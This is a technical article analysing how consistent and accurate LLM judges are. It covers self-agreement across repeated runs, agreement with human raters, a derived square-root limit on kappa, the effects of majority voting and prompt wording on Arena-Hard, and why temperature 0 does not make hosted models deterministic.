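Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the judges with the human voters on the 761 MT-Bench items. Accuracy in the table is the share of verdicts that match the majority human vote. GPT-4's verdicts came with the dataset, one per item, so its self-agreement can't be measured.

| Rater | Accuracy | Alpha with people | Alpha between its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
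| Another person | 82.7% | 0.48 | unknown |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 0.40 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 66.8% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Their discussion describes GPT-4 as the judge closest to people, but Qwen has higher values on both measures.

An accuracy of 82.7% sounds like good agreement among people, and an alpha of 0.48 sounds like poor agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the difference to chance, which accuracy ignores. That is only part of it. On 599 of the 761 items there were just two human votes, and each person's own vote helps to determine the majority label. Where two voters disagree there is no majority. If the label then follows one of the two votes, that voter counts as right and the other as wrong, and a person's accuracy is

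p + (1 − p)/2

where p is how often two people agree. An accuracy of 82.7% gives p = 65%, in line with the 63% and 67% that Zheng and colleagues reported with ties included. With one third expected by chance, 65% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. So accuracy first raises 65% to 83% by comparing people with a label they helped to make, and then leaves out the correction for chance.

The judges don't get the first of these advantages, since their verdicts aren't used to set the label. Qwen is 11 points behind people in accuracy but only 0.05 behind in alpha, which compares individual raters. Alpha is the fairer comparison, and it shows that Qwen agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, even though Qwen changed its own verdict on almost four items in ten.

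The models that gave more consistent ratings across runs also agreed more with people, but this comparison covers only three models. Llama agreed with itself barely more than it agreed with people. Such low self-agreement also limits how closely any single run can match human votes.

### Does switching off sampling hurt?

Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the judges do worse on SummaC when the temperature is set to 0, which switches off sampling to keep verdicts from changing. They conclude that "there is a trade-off between self-reliability and performance". The table shows balanced accuracy against the human labels.

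| Judge | Single run, mean and standard deviation | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

All three models lost balanced accuracy when sampling was switched off, but the losses are too small to show that switching it off hurts. Qwen lost 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation between its ordinary runs. If consistent and inconsistent summaries were equally common, that would be about ten summaries out of 5,212. Llama's loss of 0.7 points is also well within the spread of its ordinary runs, and DeepSeek's loss of 0.5 equals one standard deviation. If switching off sampling had no effect, all three models would still lose accuracy one time in eight.

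In these data, a majority of three runs is better than one run. The gain is 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for DeepSeek, and in both cases the majority beat the best of the three single runs. Llama's gain of 2.3 points is less certain because its runs varied so much. Qwen's run without sampling was 1.4 points worse than its majority vote, but that compares one run with three, so the difference shows the benefit of pooling verdicts and not any harm from switching off sampling.

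Taking the majority of three runs improves accuracy only on summaries that the judge labels correctly more than half the time. If a judge labels a summary correctly with probability q in each independent run, the majority is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. That raises 0.8 to 0.90 but lowers 0.3 to 0.22. The gains on SummaC imply that improvements on summaries with q above 0.5 outweighed losses on those with q below 0.5.

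For a judge that outputs only a label, switching off sampling should help in the same way. The judge would always give the label to which it assigns the higher probability, which is also the label that the majority of very many runs would give. But a judge that reasons first follows a single line of reasoning when sampling is off, and that line may lead to a verdict that most others would not reach. This could explain why DeepSeek and Qwen gained nothing, but not why Llama, which was told to output a single number, scored three points lower without sampling than by majority vote.

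Yamauchi and colleagues also report, on similar evidence, that a judge's scores agree better with people's when they are sampled, but they compare five pooled samples with one unsampled run. For Llama with the full prompt, the correlation with human scores was 0.593 without sampling, 0.625 for the majority of five samples and 0.641 for their mean. When they removed the criteria from Llama's prompt, the majority did slightly worse than the unsampled run, at 0.519 against 0.524. They give no correlation for a single sampled run, so readers can't separate the effect of sampling from that of pooling.

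The mean did best in every setting tested. When a judge's ratings are split between 4 and 5, the mean can be 4.5, while a majority vote gives either 4 or 5.

A program can also compute such an average without any random draws. Before a model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the program can weight the scores by these probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this average was more accurate than the single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. Haldar and colleagues used the same technique for their fluency scores in 2026, rounding the average to a whole number. This method gives the same score every time on the same machine, so a judge can be repeatable without agreeing less with people.

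Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities and have to pay for repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each question 50 times and found that the benefit of extra runs levels off after about 20.

### An earlier study with 100 runs

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had already raised the worry that switching off sampling only hides a judge's uncertainty. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, they called this "fixed randomness". A judge that would pick answer A in 55% of sampled runs and B in 45% picks A every time at temperature 0, but the choice is no better founded.

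The test to measure the uncertainty used 55 questions from three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems), SQuAD (questions about a passage of text) and MT-Bench. Five small models answered each question. Three other small open models, Starling-LM-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 1.1 7B, then judged which of the five answers was best. Each judge did this 100 times per question at each of five temperatures, with the answers in the same order every time.

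Their measure was McDonald's omega, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Here the 100 runs take the place of the questions. The method assumes that each run reflects one underlying "true" judgment plus independent error. With λ for how strongly a run reflects the true judgment and θ for the variance of its error,

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

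where the sums cover all the runs. Omega is 1 if there is no error and approaches 0 if there is nothing else.

At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Most of these values were below 0.7, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty treat as questionable. At temperature 0, omega was 1 for every judge and benchmark, as it must be when a judge gives exactly the same ratings each time.

Omega was about 0.99 in a separate test where the judges only had to mark answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. Omega was usually lower on SQuAD, where nearly all the candidate answers were correct, than on BIG-Bench Hard, where most were wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty suggest that judges struggle to choose between several good answers.

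Their values can't be read on the same scale as the alphas of Haldar and Hockenmaier, because omega describes the combined result of all 100 runs. If every run is equally good and has reliability r, the formula for k runs becomes

ω = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 20 plans for a space mission five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five, as the formula predicts.

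With 100 runs, a judge whose single runs have a reliability of only 0.1 would reach an omega of 0.92. An omega of 0.70 implies a single-run reliability of about 0.02, so either these judges' individual verdicts were almost entirely noise or the omegas are poor estimates.

The omega estimates may be unreliable. Those for MT-Bench are based on only eight questions, one from each category, and Starling's went from 0.62 to 0.48 to 0.64 as the temperature fell from 0.75 to 0.25. For Llama on BIG-Bench Hard, omega fell slightly as the temperature was lowered to 0.25, although a lower temperature should make verdicts more predictable. These problems weaken the study's rating of particular judges as acceptable or questionable, but not its argument against relying on a single run at temperature 0.

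### Newer judges and human raters

All the judges in both studies are small or medium-sized open models from 2025 or earlier. Haldar and Hockenmaier list the lack of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 as a limitation.

Some later closed models have been much steadier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score every time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98. Its scores hardly changed at a temperature of 0.3. But alpha between two judges in that study was only 0.63, so a judge can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still disagree with another judge.

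Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-run figure of 0.75 on the space missions shows that newer closed models are not consistent on every task, though with 20 plans the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.87. Neither model rated SummaC or MT-Bench, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen comes from the models and how much from the material. The original three-run test could be rerun with current models without collecting new items or human labels.

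Measuring how consistent people are would be harder. Haldar and Hockenmaier compare every judge with the usual threshold of 0.8, but nobody knows whether the MT-Bench voters would reach it if they voted twice. In SummEval, experts rated the summaries in two rounds, and the weighted kappa between experts rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after the second. They must have changed many of their scores, but the second round was meant to improve the ratings, so it doesn't show how consistent the experts would be in an independent repeat.

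## How much agreement with people an inconsistent judge can reach

A judge that changes its verdicts between runs can't match a fixed set of human labels every time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a formula gives the highest kappa such a judge can reach with those labels. Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest self-agreement a judge could have, given its reported kappa.

### Two judges that agree with people equally often

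Suppose two judges assess the same large set of items, half of which people passed. Both judges match the human label 90% of the time. One always gets the same 10% of items wrong, and people passed half of those items and failed the other half. The other judge has a 10% chance of getting an item wrong each time it judges it.

| | Fixed errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, one run | 90% | 90% |
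| Kappa with people, one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 82% |
| Self-agreement kappa | 1 | 0.64 |
| Agreement with people, majority of three runs | 90% | 97.2% |
| Agreement with people, majority of five runs | 90% | 99.1% |

If a judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, two runs agree 82% of the time, either because both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The majority verdict of three runs is right 97.2% of the time, when either all three are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243).

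The judge with random errors only needs more runs, while the other needs a better prompt or a different model.

If a judge matches people on a share a of the items, two of its runs must agree with each other on at least a² + (1 − a)² of them, whatever the mix of passes and fails. A judge with 90% agreement is therefore at least 82% consistent, and it reaches that minimum when its errors are random. Kappa has a similar limit.

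### Deriving the limit

Let p_i be the probability that the judge passes item i in any one run, and let p be the average of p_i over all items. Two independent runs both pass item i with probability p_i², and both fail it with probability (1 − p_i)². Agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)². The average of p_i² exceeds p² by exactly Var(p_i), the variance of the pass probabilities across items, and the same holds for the fails. So the agreement in excess of chance is 2Var(p_i). The most it could be is 1 − p_e = 2p(1 − p), which gives

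self-agreement kappa = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))

In *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, Kraemer (1979) proposed defining kappa for a whole population of items as the share of a single verdict's total variance that comes from differences between items. For self-agreement kappa, the rest of the variance is noise between runs.

Now let h_i be the human label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge matches it with probability p_i if people passed the item and 1 − p_i if they failed it. The same subtraction of chance agreement leaves 2Cov(p_i, h_i), twice the covariance between the judge's pass probabilities and the labels. If people also pass a share p of the items, then

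kappa with people = Cov(p_i, h_i) / (p(1 − p))

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of the labels is p(1 − p), so the covariance is at most √(Var(p_i) × p(1 − p)). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the limit:

kappa with people ≤ √(self-agreement kappa)

A judge can agree with people more than it agrees with itself, because the limit is the square root of its kappa with itself. The judge with random errors has a kappa of 0.80 with people but only 0.64 between its own runs. Comparing two runs involves two sets of random errors, while comparing one run with fixed labels involves only one. This judge is exactly at the limit because it has one pass probability for everything people passed and another for everything they failed. A judge whose pass probability varies within either group is below the limit.

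In psychology this is the attenuation result of classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in tests. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct a correlation for measurement error. The theory originally defined reliability as the squared correlation between an observed score and the true score, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains. For a judge, the "true score" is p_i, its own long-run tendency on the item, which may be wrong. A single run's correlation with that tendency is √(self-agreement kappa), and its correlation with the human labels can't be higher.

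### What the limit assumes

The derivation relies on six assumptions:

- The runs are independent draws from the same model with the same prompt and settings. A cache that returns stored answers would break this, as would a model update between runs.
- The human labels are fixed.
- Both kappas describe the same items.
- The kappa with people comes from single runs, not from a majority vote.
- The judge and the people pass the same share of items.
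- The kappas are the true values. Estimates from a small sample can exceed the limit by luck.

The square-root limit on kappa also holds when pass rates are unequal. *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) gives the formulas for kappa and for phi, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of pass-or-fail labels. The numerators are the same apart from a constant factor, and the denominators imply that a positive kappa is never larger than phi. Phi stays within the limit at any pass rates, so kappa does too, and unequal pass rates only push kappa further below it.

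Measuring self-agreement and agreement with people on the same items matters a great deal when one label is rare. Kraemer gives the example of a diagnosis that is right 95% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, in a population where 5% are sick. Its self-agreement kappa is 0.448. For a judge that looked for an equally rare kind of failure with the same accuracy, the limit on kappa with people would be √0.448, or 0.67. Its actual kappa with people would be 0.63, slightly below the limit because the judge flags 9.5% of the items and people flag 5%. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad items, the same judge would have a self-agreement kappa of 0.81 and a kappa with people of 0.90. A limit calculated from self-agreement on one sample therefore does not apply to agreement with people on the other.

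### What a reported kappa implies about reruns

The limit implies that a judge's self-agreement kappa must be at least the square of its kappa with people. A judge with a kappa of 0.85 with people must therefore have a self-agreement kappa of at least 0.72, and a judge with 0.78 must have at least 0.61. Any value from these minimums up to 1 is possible. With balanced pass-or-fail verdicts, the share of verdicts that differ between two runs is half of 1 minus the self-agreement kappa. At the two minimums, about 14% and 20% of verdicts would change.

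LiveMCP-101 gives these kappas as lower limits for results and trajectories, but they are quadratic-weighted kappas on a five-point scale, so the calculation applies only approximately. A corresponding square-root limit holds for quadratic weights if self-agreement is measured with the same weights, but the shares of changed verdicts do not carry over. As in the earlier example, one-point differences on 40% of items can leave a weighted kappa of 0.90, well above the minimum of 0.72. The reported agreement is therefore consistent with GPT-4.1 changing far more than 14% of its result scores by a point, and also with it changing none.

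### When the human labels are noisy too

Human votes also vary. If h_i is the probability that a randomly chosen person passes item i, the same derivation gives

kappa with people ≤ √(self-agreement of the judge × self-agreement of the human labels)

with both self-agreements measured as kappas. When each label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the kappa between two people takes the place of human self-agreement. Noise in the labels also raises the minimum for the judge. If the human labels had a self-agreement of 0.90, a judge with a kappa of 0.85 would need at least 0.85² / 0.90 = 0.80.

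*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scoring for spoken language tests, provides data for checking this formula. A single human rater had a reliability of 0.371, and the consensus of many raters had a reliability of 0.979. By the formula, the correlation between one rater and the consensus can be at most √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62, so single raters agreed with the consensus about as closely as their noise allowed.

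Applying the formula to Haldar and Hockenmaier's MT-Bench results separates noise from stable disagreement, which would remain after any number of runs and votes. Qwen3-32B has an alpha of 0.563 between its own runs, and people have an alpha of 0.478 with each other, so the limit on its alpha with people is √(0.563 × 0.478) = 0.52. Its actual alpha with people is 0.43. Noise accounts for the 0.48 between the limit and perfect agreement, and stable disagreement accounts for the 0.09 between the actual alpha and the limit.

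Dividing 0.43 by the limit gives 0.82, an estimate of how well Qwen's long-run preferences correlate with those of the voters as a group. For Llama 3.1 70B, the limit is 0.36, and the same ratio is 0.67. Llama was noisier than Qwen, and its long-run preferences were further from the voters'.

These calculations treat alphas as kappas. Blackman and Koval (1993) support this for two options by showing that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, which alpha extends to many raters, are equivalent in large samples under Kraemer's model. MT-Bench has three options, so the figures are rough. No single run would achieve the corrected agreement of 0.82. Schumacker points out in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction shows whether noise explains a low correlation but doesn't improve the measurements.

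Noise in human ratings sometimes barely limits how well a judge can agree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two LLM judges with nine people whose ratings of 300 responses had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Noise in one person's ratings would lower the maximum correlation with a judge only to √0.967, or about 0.98. A judge that falls far short of that must either be inconsistent or consistently disagree with people.

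### What a majority vote can repair

A majority vote helps only on items that the judge gets right more than half the time. With two more invented judges, verdicts change between runs but voting doesn't help. Both agree with people 90% of the time in a single run and are always right on the items not mentioned.

| Where the errors are | Two runs agree | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
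| Right half the time on 20% of items | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right a third of the time on 15% of items | 93.3% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

Voting makes the judge in the bottom row more consistent and less accurate.

Real judges make both fixed and random errors, and the errors can be mostly fixed. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised Qwen's balanced accuracy on the SummaC summaries only from 79.4% to 80.6%. If Qwen had been equally likely to err on every summary, the majority would have reached 89.0%.

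Qwen's alpha of 0.79 between runs is consistent with that small gain. Assuming that Qwen and the human labels both used the two categories equally often, two runs disagree on 10.6% of summaries. One of the two runs is wrong each time they disagree, so these disagreements account for an average of 5.3 percentage points of a single run's 20.6% error rate. The other 15.3 points are errors that both runs make, so about three quarters of Qwen's errors would recur on a rerun.

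Some of those repeated errors may be mistakes in the human labels. SummaC has only one label per summary. If that label is wrong, a judge that correctly disagrees with it every time will appear to repeat the same error, and voting across the judge's answers can't correct this.

### What one run can't show and two can

From one labelled run, a developer can estimate how often the judge agrees with people and which kinds of error it makes, but can't separate fixed errors from random ones. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a single verdict on an item can only give an estimated pass probability of 0 or 1, so a verdict the judge would reliably repeat looks the same as one it reached by chance.

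KR-20, a reliability coefficient that can be computed from a single run, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, not whether the judge would repeat its verdicts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers for ten facts each. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality, so it is a poor measure of the judge.

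The pattern of errors in one run can still give some evidence of whether they are random. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the facts that were missing but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and five of the 130 checklist entries accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Purely random errors are unlikely to be so concentrated. But errors could also cluster on an entry because the judge's verdicts on it vary between runs, and Zhu notes that only a second run would show how often the verdicts change.

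Running the judge a second time needs no new human labels. The share of verdicts that differ between the two runs gives the self-agreement kappa, which determines the limit on agreement with people. Combined with the existing labels, this share also shows how many of the judge's errors repeat. Of the two judges at the start of this section, the one with fixed errors would repeat all of them, while the one with random errors would repeat one in ten.

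Predicting how well a majority vote would agree with people takes at least three runs, because two runs can't distinguish some judges that benefit differently from voting. The judge that is right half the time on 20% of items and always right on the rest agrees with people 90% of the time and with itself 90% of the time. So does a judge that is always wrong on 4.7% of items and has a 5.6% chance of error on each of the others. A majority vote of three runs leaves the first judge's agreement with people at 90% but raises the second's to 94.4%.

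Rerunning the same prompt also doesn't show how its wording affects the judge's verdicts. If an ambiguous instruction leads a judge to fail the same good answers every time, those verdicts count as fixed errors, even though a small change to the prompt might remove them.

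## Repeated pairwise comparisons at fixed settings

Few studies both rerun a judge and reword its prompt on the same items. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did both with GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models by comparing their answers in pairs. The total score hardly changed between identical runs, but about one in five verdicts changed.

### GPT-4.1 on 500 Arena-Hard prompts

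Arena-Hard compares each tested model with one fixed baseline model. Yorke used 500 prompts from version 2.0 (253 on coding and 247 on mathematics) to compare GPT-4.1 mini with the baseline, o3-mini. The two models' answers stayed the same throughout. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Each time it chose one of five labels, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other.

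Yorke turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the numbers from the two orders. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. The total score is the mean of these averages over all prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so 50 means the judge favours neither model overall.

The judge was GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, pinned to a dated release that doesn't change when the provider brings out a newer one. Three identical runs on one day in October 2026 gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts (95% interval 18.4% to 24.1%).

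The self-agreement kappa was 0.763, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. This kappa gives partial credit for near misses and treats an average of +0.5 or −0.5 as a tie, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 21.2%. The square-root limit derived earlier implies that a judge with this self-agreement could reach a kappa of at most about 0.87 with a fixed set of human labels. Yorke collected no human labels, so it is unknown how close GPT-4.1 comes to that limit.

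### Why the total stays steady

Between the first two runs, the outcome changed for 105 prompts. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so nearly all the changes cancelled out in the total.

The difference of 7 prompts is consistent with chance. If each of the 105 changes were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the number of changes in each direction would have a standard deviation of √105, or about 10 prompts. A larger benchmark has a steadier total, even if its individual verdicts are no more repeatable, because opposite changes cancel out more completely relative to its size. With 2,000 prompts and the same rate of change, about 420 outcomes would change, but the typical difference would be only about 20 prompts, or 1% of the total instead of 2%.

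The changes were concentrated on prompts where the judge's preference was weak. Yorke showed this by measuring each prompt's margin (how far its average was from zero) in one run and counting changes between the other two runs.

| Margin | Smallest shift in the two labels that changes the outcome | Prompts that changed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one step, in either direction | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | one step, towards the other answer | 33.8% |
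| 1 | two steps | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | three steps | 4.3% |
| 2 | four steps | 5.5% |

Most changes were between a tie and a win or loss. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. The scoring rule creates a few of the changes, because it counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. When Yorke counted such half-point results as ties, the share of changed outcomes fell only to 19.3%.

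Yorke chose this pair of models because its published result was close to 50%, which makes changes easy to observe. A pair with a clear winner would have fewer prompts near zero and probably fewer changes.

Even a one-point change in the total can alter a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke also scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini against 27 other models with published results. It came 11th, 7th and 11th, and its rank shifted because several models near it are within about two points of one another.

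### Eight sets of instructions

Yorke then varied three parts of the instructions, in every combination. The judge used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either explained its reasoning before the verdict or gave only the label. It was either told that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task or given no description of the task. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the other seven twice each, for a total of 17 runs.

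| Setup | Total score | Ties | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 18.5% | 21.2% | |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 43.5% | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 41.0% | 7.0% | 37.7% |
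| Label only, accuracy first | 49.5 | 52.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% |
| All three changes | 49.7 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 44.3% |

The last column includes changes that a plain rerun would have produced anyway, so Yorke subtracted the average of the two setups' own rerun rates. That leaves 6.7 percentage points for the accuracy-first criteria, which barely moved the total score, and 3.8 for the coding description. Most of the 3.8 comes from the mathematics prompts, for which the description is false. The figure for the coding prompts alone is 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

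The subtraction leaves 28.2 points for the label-only setup. Part of this could arise because the label-only judge is steadier. If the default judge splits evenly between a win and a tie on some prompt and the label-only judge always calls a tie, the subtraction leaves 25 points for that prompt, although the two judges don't clearly disagree. But steadiness can't explain all of it. A judge that always gave the default setup's most common verdict would differ from a single default run at most 21.2% of the time, the rate at which two default runs differ from each other. The label-only judge differed 41.6% of the time, so on many prompts it must usually reach a different verdict from the default judge's most common one.

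Most of those differences are new ties. Compared with the default setup, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched winner. A tie can occur even when the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, because its two verdicts are then +1 and −1, which average to zero. Some of the new ties could therefore be position bias, which would repeat as reliably as a real tie. Yorke reports ties only after averaging, but has published the raw verdicts, so anyone could check.

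The label-only setup is the most repeatable but not necessarily the best judge. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, it also drops the instructions to write a reference answer and to look for errors, and those instructions might help on mathematics and code.

Of the 496 prompts with complete results, only 131 (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs, and six of those were always ties. The runs include both reruns and changes of instructions, and much of the variation comes from the label-only setups.

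Yorke checked the answers to one programming prompt by running them on the three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed all three. In an earlier run in May, the default setup gave the failing program a decisive win, and a repeat in August reversed the verdict. Those two runs did not use a pinned version of GPT-4.1, so a model update may have caused the reversal.

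In May, Yorke also tried other models as the judge, with the default instructions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, and the kappa between the two judges was 0.435. By the formula for two noisy raters, Gemini's self-agreement would have to be as low as 0.435² / 0.763, or 0.25, for noise to account for all of the disagreement. That is unlikely, so the two judges probably have different standards on many prompts.

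### Why temperature 0 does not make a hosted model deterministic

At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so identical input should give identical output. In practice, the output often varies when the model runs on a provider's servers. Horace He explained the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines.

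Rounding is the first part of the explanation. Computers store the numbers in a language model's calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model adds very many numbers for every token it writes.

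Rounding makes the output vary only if the order of the additions changes. Horace He shows that timing differences between a chip's processors, a common explanation, don't cause this change, because the operations a language model uses to produce text generally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which processor finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time.

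The order changes because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch to save time, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending the request can't see or control. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at different times.

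These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two outputs can diverge completely from that point. If the output is a judge's reasoning, it may end in a different verdict.

He tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the server's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

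That solution is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. Customers of a commercial provider can't install either one themselves.

Other evidence also suggests that rounding contributes to differences in outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the model always choosing the most likely token. Outputs diverged much less with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, than with the usual 16-bit format.

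Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on hosted models in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, before this explanation appeared. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

The chosen answers varied less between runs than the text around them. In public relations, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 92.7% of questions but wrote identical text for only 37.3%. In college mathematics, it chose the same option in all ten runs for 50% of questions and wrote identical text for none. A judge's explanation can likewise vary from run to run while its verdict stays the same.

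Atil and colleagues had no access to the providers' servers, so they could only guess at the cause. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, the results were deterministic. This is consistent with the batching explanation and with the perfect self-agreement that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found for open models at temperature 0.

They also found that longer outputs were less stable, which may be why Yorke's label-only judge repeats its verdicts so consistently. If an output had a 0.2% chance of diverging at each token, a five-token label would diverge about 1% of the time and a 500-token explanation about 63% of the time. Not every divergence changes the verdict, but a long explanation has many more chances to diverge in a way that does. The evidence that length itself matters is indirect, because hard questions tend to produce longer and less certain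 answers, and Yorke's label-only setup also changed other instructions.

No one outside OpenAI has confirmed that batch size causes GPT-4.1's outputs to vary. The variation could also come from running the model on different kinds of chips, or from a model design in which other requests in the batch affect which parts of the network process a given token.

### Other judges at temperature 0

Some judges vary much less than GPT-4.1 did. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges up to ten times each at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. On two pairwise benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and an older version of Arena-Hard, the judges compared ten models with a fixed baseline. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer separately, and Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher or whether they tied.

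| Judge | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Each figure is the average share of comparisons on which two runs disagree, so the first two columns can be compared with Yorke's 21.2%. The choice of models is a more likely reason for the gap than output format. Yorke chose a closely matched pair, while Ayyagari's ten models varied widely in strength and faced early versions of GPT-4. Yorke's outcomes also combine two verdicts, either of which can change. Yorke suggests that output format may be the main reason, since the label-only setups fall within Ayyagari's range, but Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict.

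Disagreement is again low on average but concentrated in a group of unstable items. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, a random pair of runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. That rate would be only 20% if one run differed from the other nine, so many of these verdicts were split fairly evenly.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also consistent in *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attempts to get around models' safety training, which sent each test prompt ten times at temperature 0. Outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, so some of Haiku's consistency on the judging task could still come from the platform returning stored answers, and the true rates of inconsistency for all four judges may be higher.

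Gemini's top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

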